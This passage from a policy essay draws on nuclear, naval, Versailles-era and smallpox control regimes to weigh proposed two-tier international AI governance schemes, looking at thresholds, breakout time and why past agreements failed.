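Denaturing means mixing nuclear material with another isotope of the same element, so that it still works in a reactor but is hard to use in a bomb.

The consultants rejected an Authority with a monopoly over the whole field, which they thought would be "hard to live under" and might lose public support. Open competition in the safe areas would also have kept the Authority's experts in touch with outsiders. Acheson's committee praised this feature in its covering letter, part of Famous Trials' *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. But the lower tier would have depended heavily on the upper one, because only the Authority could make fuel for the safe power reactors. The consultants calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor, so the Authority would have produced roughly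 half of all nuclear power.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspection alone could not work. If nations ran plutonium reactors and promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to judge what each lawful reactor was for, and rivals would keep suspecting one another. If only an international Authority could run these reactors and mine uranium, anyone else doing so would be a "red light", in the report's words, whatever their purpose.

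They also wanted the Authority to do research, because an agency that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise new dangers. It would even study atomic explosives, to be the first to learn if another material became dangerous. This is also a good argument for exempting a joint AI laboratory, because people who work above the threshold would probably know better than outside inspectors what to look for below it. But, like MAGIC in Miotti's version, the Authority would have had a say in the limits on everyone else.

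MAGIC is the closest AI equivalent to the 1946 plan, since only an international body could train AI above the threshold. The main difference is that possessing the means to break the rules would not itself signal a violation. Under the 1946 plan, nobody outside the Authority could have owned a uranium mine, whereas MAGIC's capped developers would keep the same kinds of chips that an illegal training run needs. The proposal to pool most of the world's frontier computing power under an international organisation is closer to the 1946 plan in this respect.

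The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no lasting advantage. According to the report, that government would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. MacAskill's plan to keep half of the project's computers outside the United States follows similar reasoning, but a government that seized a data centre could start using the models in it the same day.

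### Denatured fuel and the moving line

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report made the Authority responsible for re-examining the line between safe and dangerous work, which the consultants expected to move "from time to time in either direction". It left open which changes would need the consent of individual nations, which would need only a UN body's approval, and which the Authority could make alone. It also did not explain how to take an activity classed as safe away from nations once it proved dangerous. Governments in a two-tier AI regime would face the same question whenever they lowered the threshold below the level of existing models.

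The line was in doubt within two weeks of the State Department publishing the plan on 28 March 1946. On 9 April the department released a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, which forms part of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The scientists explained that removing a denaturant would take a plant like the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, though smaller. Building it and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but it would be unwise to count on even one year unless others could be reasonably sure that no such plant already existed.

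Plutonium turned out to be the greater problem. The Department of Energy's *Additional information concerning underground nuclear weapon test of reactor-grade plutonium* describes a successful American test in 1962 that used plutonium of the kind the consultants had hoped would be unusable in weapons. The government kept this secret until 1977. Denaturing works better for uranium, because low-enriched fuel can't be used in a bomb until it is enriched further. The safety of that fuel therefore depends on who has enrichment plants.

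An AI equivalent of denatured fuel would be a very large model that its developer had kept from learning to do AI research. Forethought would permit such models, but adapting one to do that research would probably take far less equipment than enriching denatured fuel for use in a weapon.

Another of the plan's assumptions, that uranium was scarce, failed within about ten years. The consultants thought control was feasible because nuclear energy required uranium, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report says control would be "vastly more difficult" if clay or iron would do. Uranium remained essential, but *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that by the 1950s there was too much of it for an international body to control the mines.

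Enrichment also became easier to hide. The Oak Ridge plants were huge and used a great deal of electricity. The consultants thought such plants would probably always be like this, but warned that it was "not a law of nature". Gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed, later did the same work in much smaller buildings with about a fiftieth of the electricity. An Authority set up in 1946 would have had to redesign its inspections within a generation.

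### Baruch's changes and the vote

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) kept the division between safe and dangerous work and the provision for revising it. He added fixed punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), Baruch also reduced the Authority's role and left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

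The order of the steps favoured the United States. An early survey would reveal Soviet uranium resources while the Americans still had their bombs and could back out. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. This advantage predated Baruch's plan. The consultants had also made raw materials the Authority's first task, and the Acheson-Lilienthal Report assures American readers that they would be in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down during the transition.

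Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and the veto would remain. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to the commission's report to the United Nations (1946), Poland's delegate had argued that proceeding had no benefit until the permanent members agreed in principle. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

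Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to threaten Soviet security, and by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), however, speculates that milder American demands might have got the plan a more serious hearing.

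The dispute over the veto may have been irrelevant. Acheson and other critics observed that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse whatever the voting rule. The same argument could apply to votes to punish the United States or China for breaking an AI treaty.

American confidence also reduced the pressure to compromise. The consultants expected the American monopoly to erode over five to twenty years, and many officials thought they could stay ahead in any arms race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after that estimate. If the United States is as confident about its lead in AI, it will have little reason to share control.

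Governments never tried the plan, so there is no evidence about whether the Authority would have caught violators, revised the line fairly or kept its monopoly. The history is useful mainly as evidence about bargaining. A two-tier AI regime that required China to declare its chips while the United States kept its lead would repeat the problem Wallace described. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly. Governments later attempted roughly that, although one failed negotiation is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

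### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, was a much weaker successor to the proposed Authority. It inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. Its inspections became part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970.

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections to check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

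The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty resembles the bargain that a two-tier AI regime would offer, in which most states accept a lower limit in exchange for access to the technology. The main difference is that the treaty's upper tier consists of rival states with separate arsenals rather than a joint body. The treaty did not stop these states from racing one another, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads rose from nearly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, before falling to about 12,000 in 2025. This history gives little reason to think that a cap on everyone else makes the upper tier cautious.

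The Non-Proliferation Treaty is better evidence about whether states will accept a lower status. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Five countries had tested them when the treaty opened for signature, and nine have them now. DeVolpi counted 185 states without nuclear weapons in 2015.

| What happened | States |
|---|---|
| Never joined, and have nuclear weapons | India, Israel, Pakistan |
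| Joined, announced withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | North Korea |
| Dismantled its own bombs | South Africa, which had built six |
| Gave up Soviet warheads on its territory | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine |
| Gave up a secret programme | Libya, in 2003 |
| Ran a secret programme as a member | Iraq, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War |

It is hard to say how much of this restraint the treaty caused because, as Nuclear Policy 101 observes, any explanation of why something did not happen is open to dispute. Germany, Japan and South Korea agreed not to build nuclear weapons but kept the protection of American ones. A capped state might want the joint laboratory's systems to protect it in a similar way, but Forethought's Intelsat plan offers only a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty.

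North Korea's departure shows how a state can use its time in the lower tier to prepare to leave it. North Korea built up its reactor and plutonium work while it was a member. The treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but North Korea had given notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect, so in 2003 it declared that it could leave almost at once. In the earlier example of an AI breakout, a state needed 8.1 weeks, so it could finish its system before even the full three months' notice expired.

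Many countries resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division of states into two classes. India refused to join for that reason, and the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called it "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, which none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Despite such resentment, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. A joint AI laboratory could cause less resentment if capped states owned part of it. But those states would also give up more than non-nuclear states do, because a country can generate nuclear electricity without having a bomb, whereas the most capable AI models are likely to be the most useful commercially.

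### How lawful enrichment brings a state close to a bomb

The treaty leaves states in control of much of what the consultants wanted to take away from them. Nuclear Policy 101 notes that states may enrich uranium, separate plutonium from used fuel and keep both, under inspection. The consultants had considered this arrangement and thought it could not work.

The difficulty is that making reactor fuel is also the first stage of making material for a bomb. Truman said in October 1945 that all the initial steps in producing nuclear material are the same for peaceful and military purposes, according to a congressional study of the Baruch Plan on govinfo. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need, by removing the much more common uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Typical reactor fuel has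 about 26, and weapons-grade uranium has far fewer than one. A state that makes reactor fuel has therefore removed about four-fifths of the unwanted atoms and done well over half of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

A capped AI developer that had trained a model right up to the threshold, as in the earlier breakout example, would be in a similar position. In both cases, inspectors can notice a violation only during the remaining work.

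### Iran's numerical cap

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China) was meant to lengthen that remaining part. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and could have produced enough material for a bomb in two or three months. The United States wanted to extend this to at least a year for the first ten years of the agreement. The negotiators combined several limits, each of which has a rough AI equivalent.

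| Limit on Iran | Level | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of enrichment | 3.67 per cent for 15 years | Training compute of one model |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg for 15 years | Models that a developer could train further |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | About 5,000 for 10 years | Chips |
| Work on better centrifuges | Restricted for about 10 years | Research on better methods |

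The 3.67 per cent limit on enrichment would have done little alone, because Iran could have further enriched the roughly 10 tonnes of low-enriched uranium it had before the agreement. The agreement let it keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. That amount contained only about 7 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA's accounting threshold for one bomb is 25 kg. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI have an equivalent of the enrichment limit but not of the limit on centrifuges.

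The Iran nuclear agreement is therefore the best precedent for designing a cap around breakout time. It differs from a two-tier AI regime mainly because it limited only Iran and not the other parties, and because no joint body did the forbidden work on Iran's behalf.

The limits worked for about three years. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to them, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran exceeded the limits on its uranium stock and enrichment in July 2019 and began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kg at that level, and its breakout time had fallen to a week or two at most. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites that month and the United States bombed three of them. After the attacks, inspectors could no longer check where the enriched uranium was.

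The agreement addressed the problem that had preoccupied Baruch, the use of the veto to protect violators. If a party complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the veto favored the party that had complained. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China rejected the result, and in October Iran declared that it was no longer bound by the agreement's limits. An AI treaty could borrow the procedure, but it would still need the main powers to respect the outcome.

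The collapse also suggests that the strongest party to an AI treaty might be the one to break it. The strongest party to the nuclear deal left first, while Iran was still complying. Restoring the original limits would not fully restore the original breakout time, because Iran had since learned to build better centrifuges. A capped country that left an AI treaty for a few years would likewise keep whatever methods it had discovered.

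### A shared enrichment plant

American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional enrichment consortium in the spring of 2025. Iran and neighbours such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would share a plant that made reactor fuel for all of them. In the versions the United States favoured, Iran would eventually give up its own enrichment or keep it at a low level under strict limits. Such an arrangement would combine a joint facility with national caps, as a two-tier AI regime would.

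The two governments disagreed mainly about where the plant would be, and the United States reportedly wanted it outside Iran. Iranian officials were willing to consider a consortium, but not as a substitute for enrichment on Iranian soil. They had reason to be wary of a foreign plant. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, an enrichment company in France, but after the 1979 revolution Iran never received enriched uranium from the company. A country that bought shares in Intelsat for AGI could face the same risk.

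Joint enrichment can work commercially. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed a treaty in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their company, Urenco, is still a major supplier of enriched uranium. But in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its bomb programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco's plants were under international safeguards, but those inspections track uranium and do not prevent employees from taking designs.

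A fuel consortium sells reactor fuel, a standard product with several suppliers, and a member that cannot make fuel can still run its power stations. A joint AI laboratory would sell something that capped developers could not lawfully make. Members would depend on it much more than on a fuel plant, and it would be much harder to replace if it cut them off.

### What uranium cannot tell us about compute

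The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink every year, and the IAEA has used the same figure, 25 kg, for more than forty years. The compute needed for a given AI capability falls threefold a year on the lower estimates, a rate that would cut 25 kg to about 100 grams in five years. Better centrifuges did make enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, but these improvements came decades apart, and each state still had to build the machines. A new training method, by contrast, can spread through a paper and let every capped developer do more with its existing chips.

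Uranium is also hard to steal without inspectors noticing that some is missing. They can weigh what enters and leaves a plant and investigate any difference. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check at the laboratory would not reveal the theft.

Nuclear weapons also bring diminishing returns. Zaidi and Dafoe note that once a state can reliably retaliate after an attack, more weapons add little strategic value. This made it easier for nuclear powers to accept limits on one another later in the Cold War. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the returns to AI would diminish in the same way, so a state below an AI threshold might reasonably fear that the joint laboratory's advantage would never stop growing.

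Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that in 1946 everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, while the danger of an AI accident is more theoretical. Negotiators for a two-tier regime might therefore have to ask for larger economic sacrifices, with less public fear to help win agreement.

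In some respects AI would be easier to control than nuclear technology. Today's great powers know much more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946. Only a few plants can make the most advanced chips, whereas many countries have uranium deposits. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. If governments controlled new production, the stock of chips that a state could use for a breakout would shrink without confiscation.

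## Naval treaties, German disarmament and smallpox stocks

In 1922 the five largest naval powers slowed an arms race by agreeing how many of their biggest warships each could keep and when it could replace them as they wore out. Their treaty set unequal limits for different countries, as did the Treaty of Versailles for Germany and the World Health Organization's rules on smallpox. Navies got around their limits by building ships that the treaty barely covered. Germany developed forbidden weapons abroad, and biologists learned to make viruses without having a sample.

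### Battleships and cruisers

The Washington Naval Treaty covered aircraft carriers and capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. Under the text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), a country could build as many other warships as it liked, provided none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches.

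The 10,000-ton limit was generous because the British did not want to scrap their newest large cruisers, the Hawkins class, which were just under 10,000 tons and had 7.5-inch guns. Most existing cruisers were much smaller. But once 10,000 tons was the maximum, an admiral who ordered a 7,000-ton cruiser could expect to meet a larger one, so the maximum became the standard size. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* describes a competition in these "treaty cruisers" and in long-range submarines, which the treaty did not limit. France and Japan took particular advantage of the gap to make up for having fewer battleships.

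The powers failed to agree on limits for smaller ships at Geneva in 1927. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set most of the missing limits for the three largest navies, but France and Italy did not accept its cruiser limits. The table's 1930 cruiser figures come from Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog.

| Limit | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
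| Capital ships, 1922 (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers, 1922 | No total | No total | No total | No total | No total |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 (ships) | 18 | 15 | 12 | No total | No total |
| Light cruisers, 1930 (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | No total | No total |

The London treaty classed cruisers as light or heavy by gun size, with the line at 6.1 inches, but a light cruiser could still weigh 10,000 tons. The United States and Japan soon designed very large light cruisers with fifteen guns each. Japan designed its Mogami class to take 8-inch guns later, and fitted them in 1939 and 1940, when the treaty no longer applied. A capped AI developer that trained a model right up to the threshold would be similarly prepared to exceed it once the cap no longer applied.

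Some navies broke the size limit. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but they displaced more than 11,000. The treaties required governments to tell one another the size of new capital ships and carriers, but provided no inspectors to check the figures.

The cruiser race suggests that a limit on the size of each item needs a limit on the total as well. MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI set no limit on the total, so under a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP a company with the chips for 10²⁷ could lawfully train a hundred models. The naval lesson applies only if those models, or the inference compute that neither plan limits, could reasonably substitute for one larger model. Cruisers were only a partial substitute for battleships, because they could scout and attack merchant ships but could not survive a fight with a battleship. The limits on capital ships therefore remained valuable despite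 the cruiser race. Similarly, a hundred specialised models might do most commercial work as well as the joint laboratory's best model and still fail at the hardest research. If they could do that research too, the cap would restrict very little.

### Why Japan left

Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships and accepted 60. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. The exchange made sense for Japan because a larger American fleet without nearby bases would have struggled to attack it. Similarly, a state below an AI threshold might value limits on what the joint laboratory can do to it more than a share of the profits.

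The exchange did not satisfy the Japanese navy for long. The London treaty gave Japan 70 per cent of the American tonnage in light cruisers and two-thirds as many heavy cruisers, but many officers were furious at any ratio below 70 per cent in the heavy class. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the terms. *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, by the historian Ian Johnson, places the naval ratios among several Japanese grievances. The Western powers had refused to put a clause on racial equality into the peace treaties of 1919, and in 1924 the United States passed an anti-Japanese immigration law. Army officers occupied Manchuria in 1931 without their government's consent, and Japan left the League of Nations after the League refused to recognise the conquest. By then, a few more cruisers would probably not have kept Japan in the naval treaties.

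Japan gave two years' notice in December 1934, as the treaties required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. The remaining powers signed a weaker treaty that limited the size of ships but not total tonnage. According to the US State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, the United States, Britain and France concluded in 1938 that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and raised their own limit to 45,000. Japan had refused to disclose its plans, and even the new limit was too low to match the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons that Japan had begun in 1937.

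A two-tier AI regime without China could come under the same pressure. Members that suspected a Chinese developer of training much larger models would be tempted to raise the threshold for their own companies, perhaps on little evidence. The naval powers had no joint fleet to rely on, but the AI regime's joint laboratory would reduce that pressure if its lead reassured members that they didn't need stronger national developers.

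### Germany under Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany an army of 100,000 men but no tanks, military aircraft, submarines or poison gas. The victors accepted no comparable limits. They told the German delegation that the restrictions were also among the "first steps" towards reducing everyone's armaments, according to the US State Department's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*. Apart from the naval treaties, little general disarmament followed. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, blames the later instability more on this failure to disarm than on the coercion of Germany.

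Germany made the most of what the Treaty of Versailles allowed. The treaty limited new armoured ships to 10,000 tons, the same figure as for a Washington cruiser, but did not limit the size of their guns. Engineers welded the hulls and saved weight elsewhere so that they could fit 11-inch guns to ships of about that size. The first of these "pocket battleships", launched in 1931, was slightly over the limit. The army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, trained the men of his small force to become the leaders of a much larger one.

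The Allies also considered the French commander Ferdinand Foch's proposal to limit Germany's military budget, but left it out of the treaty. Tanner notes that Germany used this freedom to invest heavily in military research. A cap on training compute that did not limit research would give AI developers a similar opportunity.

Some of the most important work took place in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors had no authority. Johnson describes three joint sites:

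- At Lipetsk, which Germany leased in 1925, hundreds of German airmen and mechanics trained, and companies tested new aircraft.
- At Tomka, chemists developed ways to use poison gas, especially from the air.
- At Kama, more than 200 German and Soviet students learned to use armoured vehicles, and German companies worked on new tanks.

In return, the Soviet Union got German technology and training. German and Soviet officers had opposing ideologies but a common enemy in Poland.

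The treaty let inspectors go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they wished (US State Department, *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*). The commission for land forces carried out 33,381 inspections and paid informers up to 2.5 per cent of the value of any hidden weapons they revealed. But the treaty did not define war material, so inspectors had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles counted.

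According to Tanner, a general inspection in the mid-1920s found that Germany had complied with 95 per cent of the disarmament terms. That figure could be accurate and still be a poor measure of the danger, because it excluded German tank and aircraft development in Russia. An AI inspectorate that accounted for 95 per cent of a country's chips would have the same problem if the country's best researchers were working elsewhere.

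Historians disagree about how much the secret work mattered. Johnson argues that Germany could not have started the Second World War without it, and says in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* that almost every tank Germany had at the start of the war drew on engineering done in the Soviet Union. Tanner considers the effect of the 1920s violations on German strength in the late 1930s debatable, though he thinks the forbidden production and testing were more serious than the illegal training of troops. Even on the more cautious view, Germany saved years of development by preparing designs and officers before it could use them openly.

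### How enforcement faded

The Allies were soon divided, with France wanting to keep Germany weak and Britain wanting to bring it back into the European order, while the United States never ratified the treaty. In 1923 the Allies changed the inspection commission's voting rule from a majority to unanimity, which gave British officers a veto, and the commission's work slowed. That same year, French and Belgian troops occupied the industrial Ruhr over unpaid reparations. Germany responded with passive resistance, which stopped most inspections for almost two years. An AI treaty that used the same sanctions for breaches of the threshold and for trade disputes could lose its inspectors over trade, the less important issue.

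On 3 December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed arms shipments from German-funded plants in Russia to the German army. Nine days later the Allies agreed to withdraw the commission, and it left at the end of January. According to Johnson, the commission stated in its final report that Germany had never fully disarmed. The Allies had good evidence of cheating, but Britain in particular considered good relations with Germany more important.

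When Germany announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions in March 1935, the Council of the League of Nations only condemned it. In June Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy 35 per cent as large as Britain's, with submarine tonnage up to 45 per cent of the British total, although Versailles had banned German submarines. Britain, the strongest naval power, had in effect moved the threshold without the agreement of the other parties to the treaty.

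Versailles shows that a threshold can keep a state's present forces small while the state improves its ability to exceed the threshold later. For AI, the danger would be greatest if a capped state had a partner outside the treaty with enough chips, could bring the results home, and faced enforcing states that were unwilling to act on what they learned. Bringing the results home is much easier than it was for Germany, because a model's weights fit on a portable drive. Finding a partner depends on the treaty's membership, since a global regime would leave no state outside it. A capped state would not necessarily be as hostile as Germany, which had its limits imposed after losing a war. A state that joined an AI regime for chips and profits would have something to lose by cheating.

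### Two laboratories for smallpox

The World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories around the world destroyed or gave up their samples. Only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia may now keep the live virus. A WHO committee, set up in 1999 under an Assembly resolution, oversees all research with the live virus, the inspection of both sites and the distribution of the virus's DNA.

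Other laboratories can work below a threshold. Miller, in *7 recommendations on smallpox*, reports a committee proposal to let them use fragments of up to 20 per cent of the virus's genome, and WHO's guidelines now allow no other laboratory to hold more than that. The threshold is very clear, and WHO has no need to keep lowering it as methods improve, because the genome's length does not change and a fifth of it cannot cause smallpox.

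The smallpox arrangement rests on World Health Assembly resolutions and WHO recommendations rather than an arms treaty, and these depend on governments to put them into national law. The separate Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The two authorised laboratories belong to individual states, so the arrangement provides shared oversight but not a joint laboratory.

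Even with hardly any demand for the virus, control has been imperfect. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, says the programme produced smallpox as a weapon after eradication. In 2014 staff at a US government laboratory near Washington found six forgotten vials from the 1950s in a storage room, and at least two held live virus. The exemption has also lasted longer than planned. In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying the remaining stocks in June 1999, but it allowed the two laboratories to keep them temporarily for research on drugs, tests and vaccines. The laboratories still had the stocks more than 25 years later. A joint AI laboratory with a temporary mandate would probably also find good reasons to continue.

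### When possession stops being the bottleneck

The greater challenge came from DNA synthesis, in which a company makes DNA from a sequence stored in a computer file. A team at the University of Alberta in Canada used it to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to be a serious danger to people. The team had no sample of horsepox. It bought fragments of the virus's DNA by mail order for about $100,000 and joined them to produce infectious virus. News of the work came out in 2017, and the team published it in 2018.

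The smallpox genome is public, so restricting who may hold the virus can no longer guarantee that nobody else will obtain it. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*, a scientific review, concludes that reconstructing the virus is now possible. Nobody is known to have done it. The Canadian researchers replied to critics that the work was still far from easy, because it requires advanced training, expert knowledge that published methods leave out, and good facilities, and that smallpox DNA was not available by mail order.

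WHO says it convened two groups of experts in 2015 to assess the risks of recreating the smallpox virus and what guidance laboratories needed. They concluded that cheaper synthesis had increased the risk that smallpox would return, and they wanted the rules on its DNA revised urgently and backed by national law. WHO's *Preparedness in the event of a smallpox outbreak* (2017) lists synthetic biology among the ways an outbreak could start, and notes that WHO has updated its recommendations on making and handling smallpox DNA. Part of the responsibility for controlling the virus has therefore moved from the two laboratories to the companies that sell DNA, many of which check orders for dangerous sequences.

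The smallpox case suggests that a threshold based on possession weakens once people can make the forbidden item from public information and materials they can lawfully buy. The same would apply to AI if a developer could recreate an above-threshold model using published methods and permitted chips. That is difficult now, but better methods could eventually make it possible on a small, unmonitored cluster. Guarding the joint laboratory's weights would then give little protection, and governments would have to rely on chip suppliers and cloud companies, as WHO now partly relies on DNA companies.

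The long survival of the smallpox rules is weak evidence that an AI cap would last. Few laboratories need the live virus, and nobody can make money selling it, but a company kept below an AI threshold would have a strong commercial reason to look for a way around it.

### Has anyone combined the two tiers?

No historical regime appears to have reserved the upper tier of a technology for a joint programme while capping national programmes below it. Several had only one of these features or were never put into practice.

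| Regime | Exclusive joint body | Caps on national programmes | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal plan, 1946 | Yes | Yes | Never |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | No, five states have separate arsenals | Yes | Since 1970 |
| Washington and London naval treaties | No | Yes, at unequal levels | 1923 to 1936 |
| Versailles limits on Germany | No | Germany only | From 1920, openly broken by 1935 |
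| Smallpox rules | No, two national laboratories under WHO oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Intelsat | Yes, for a global commercial satellite system | No limit on how good national satellites could be | From 1964 |
| European Defence Community | Partly, a common army | Yes, on arms production | Never |

Intelsat is the closest example of a two-tier regime that worked, but its restrictions protected the joint system's business. A member could build a more advanced satellite than Intelsat's for domestic use, while a two-tier AI regime would forbid the equivalent in AI.

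In 1952, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create the European Defence Community. It would have put most of their forces in Europe into a common army and required a joint authority to approve their weapons production. France had proposed the idea as a way to rearm West Germany safely, but its parliament rejected the treaty in 1954. An alliance, the Western European Union, replaced it, limiting West Germany's arms production and sending inspectors to check. Tanner dates the end of these controls to 1986. West Germany accepted them as a partner, and they lasted much longer than the Versailles limits, though the presence of American troops and a common fear of the Soviet Union also helped.

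The lack of a precedent does not show that a two-tier AI regime is impossible, since few technologies have led governments to consider one. But the two fullest attempts both failed before they began because an essential state refused to give up national control. The Soviet Union, which was behind in the technology and wanted to catch up, refused in 1946, and France refused in 1954 even though it had designed the plan.
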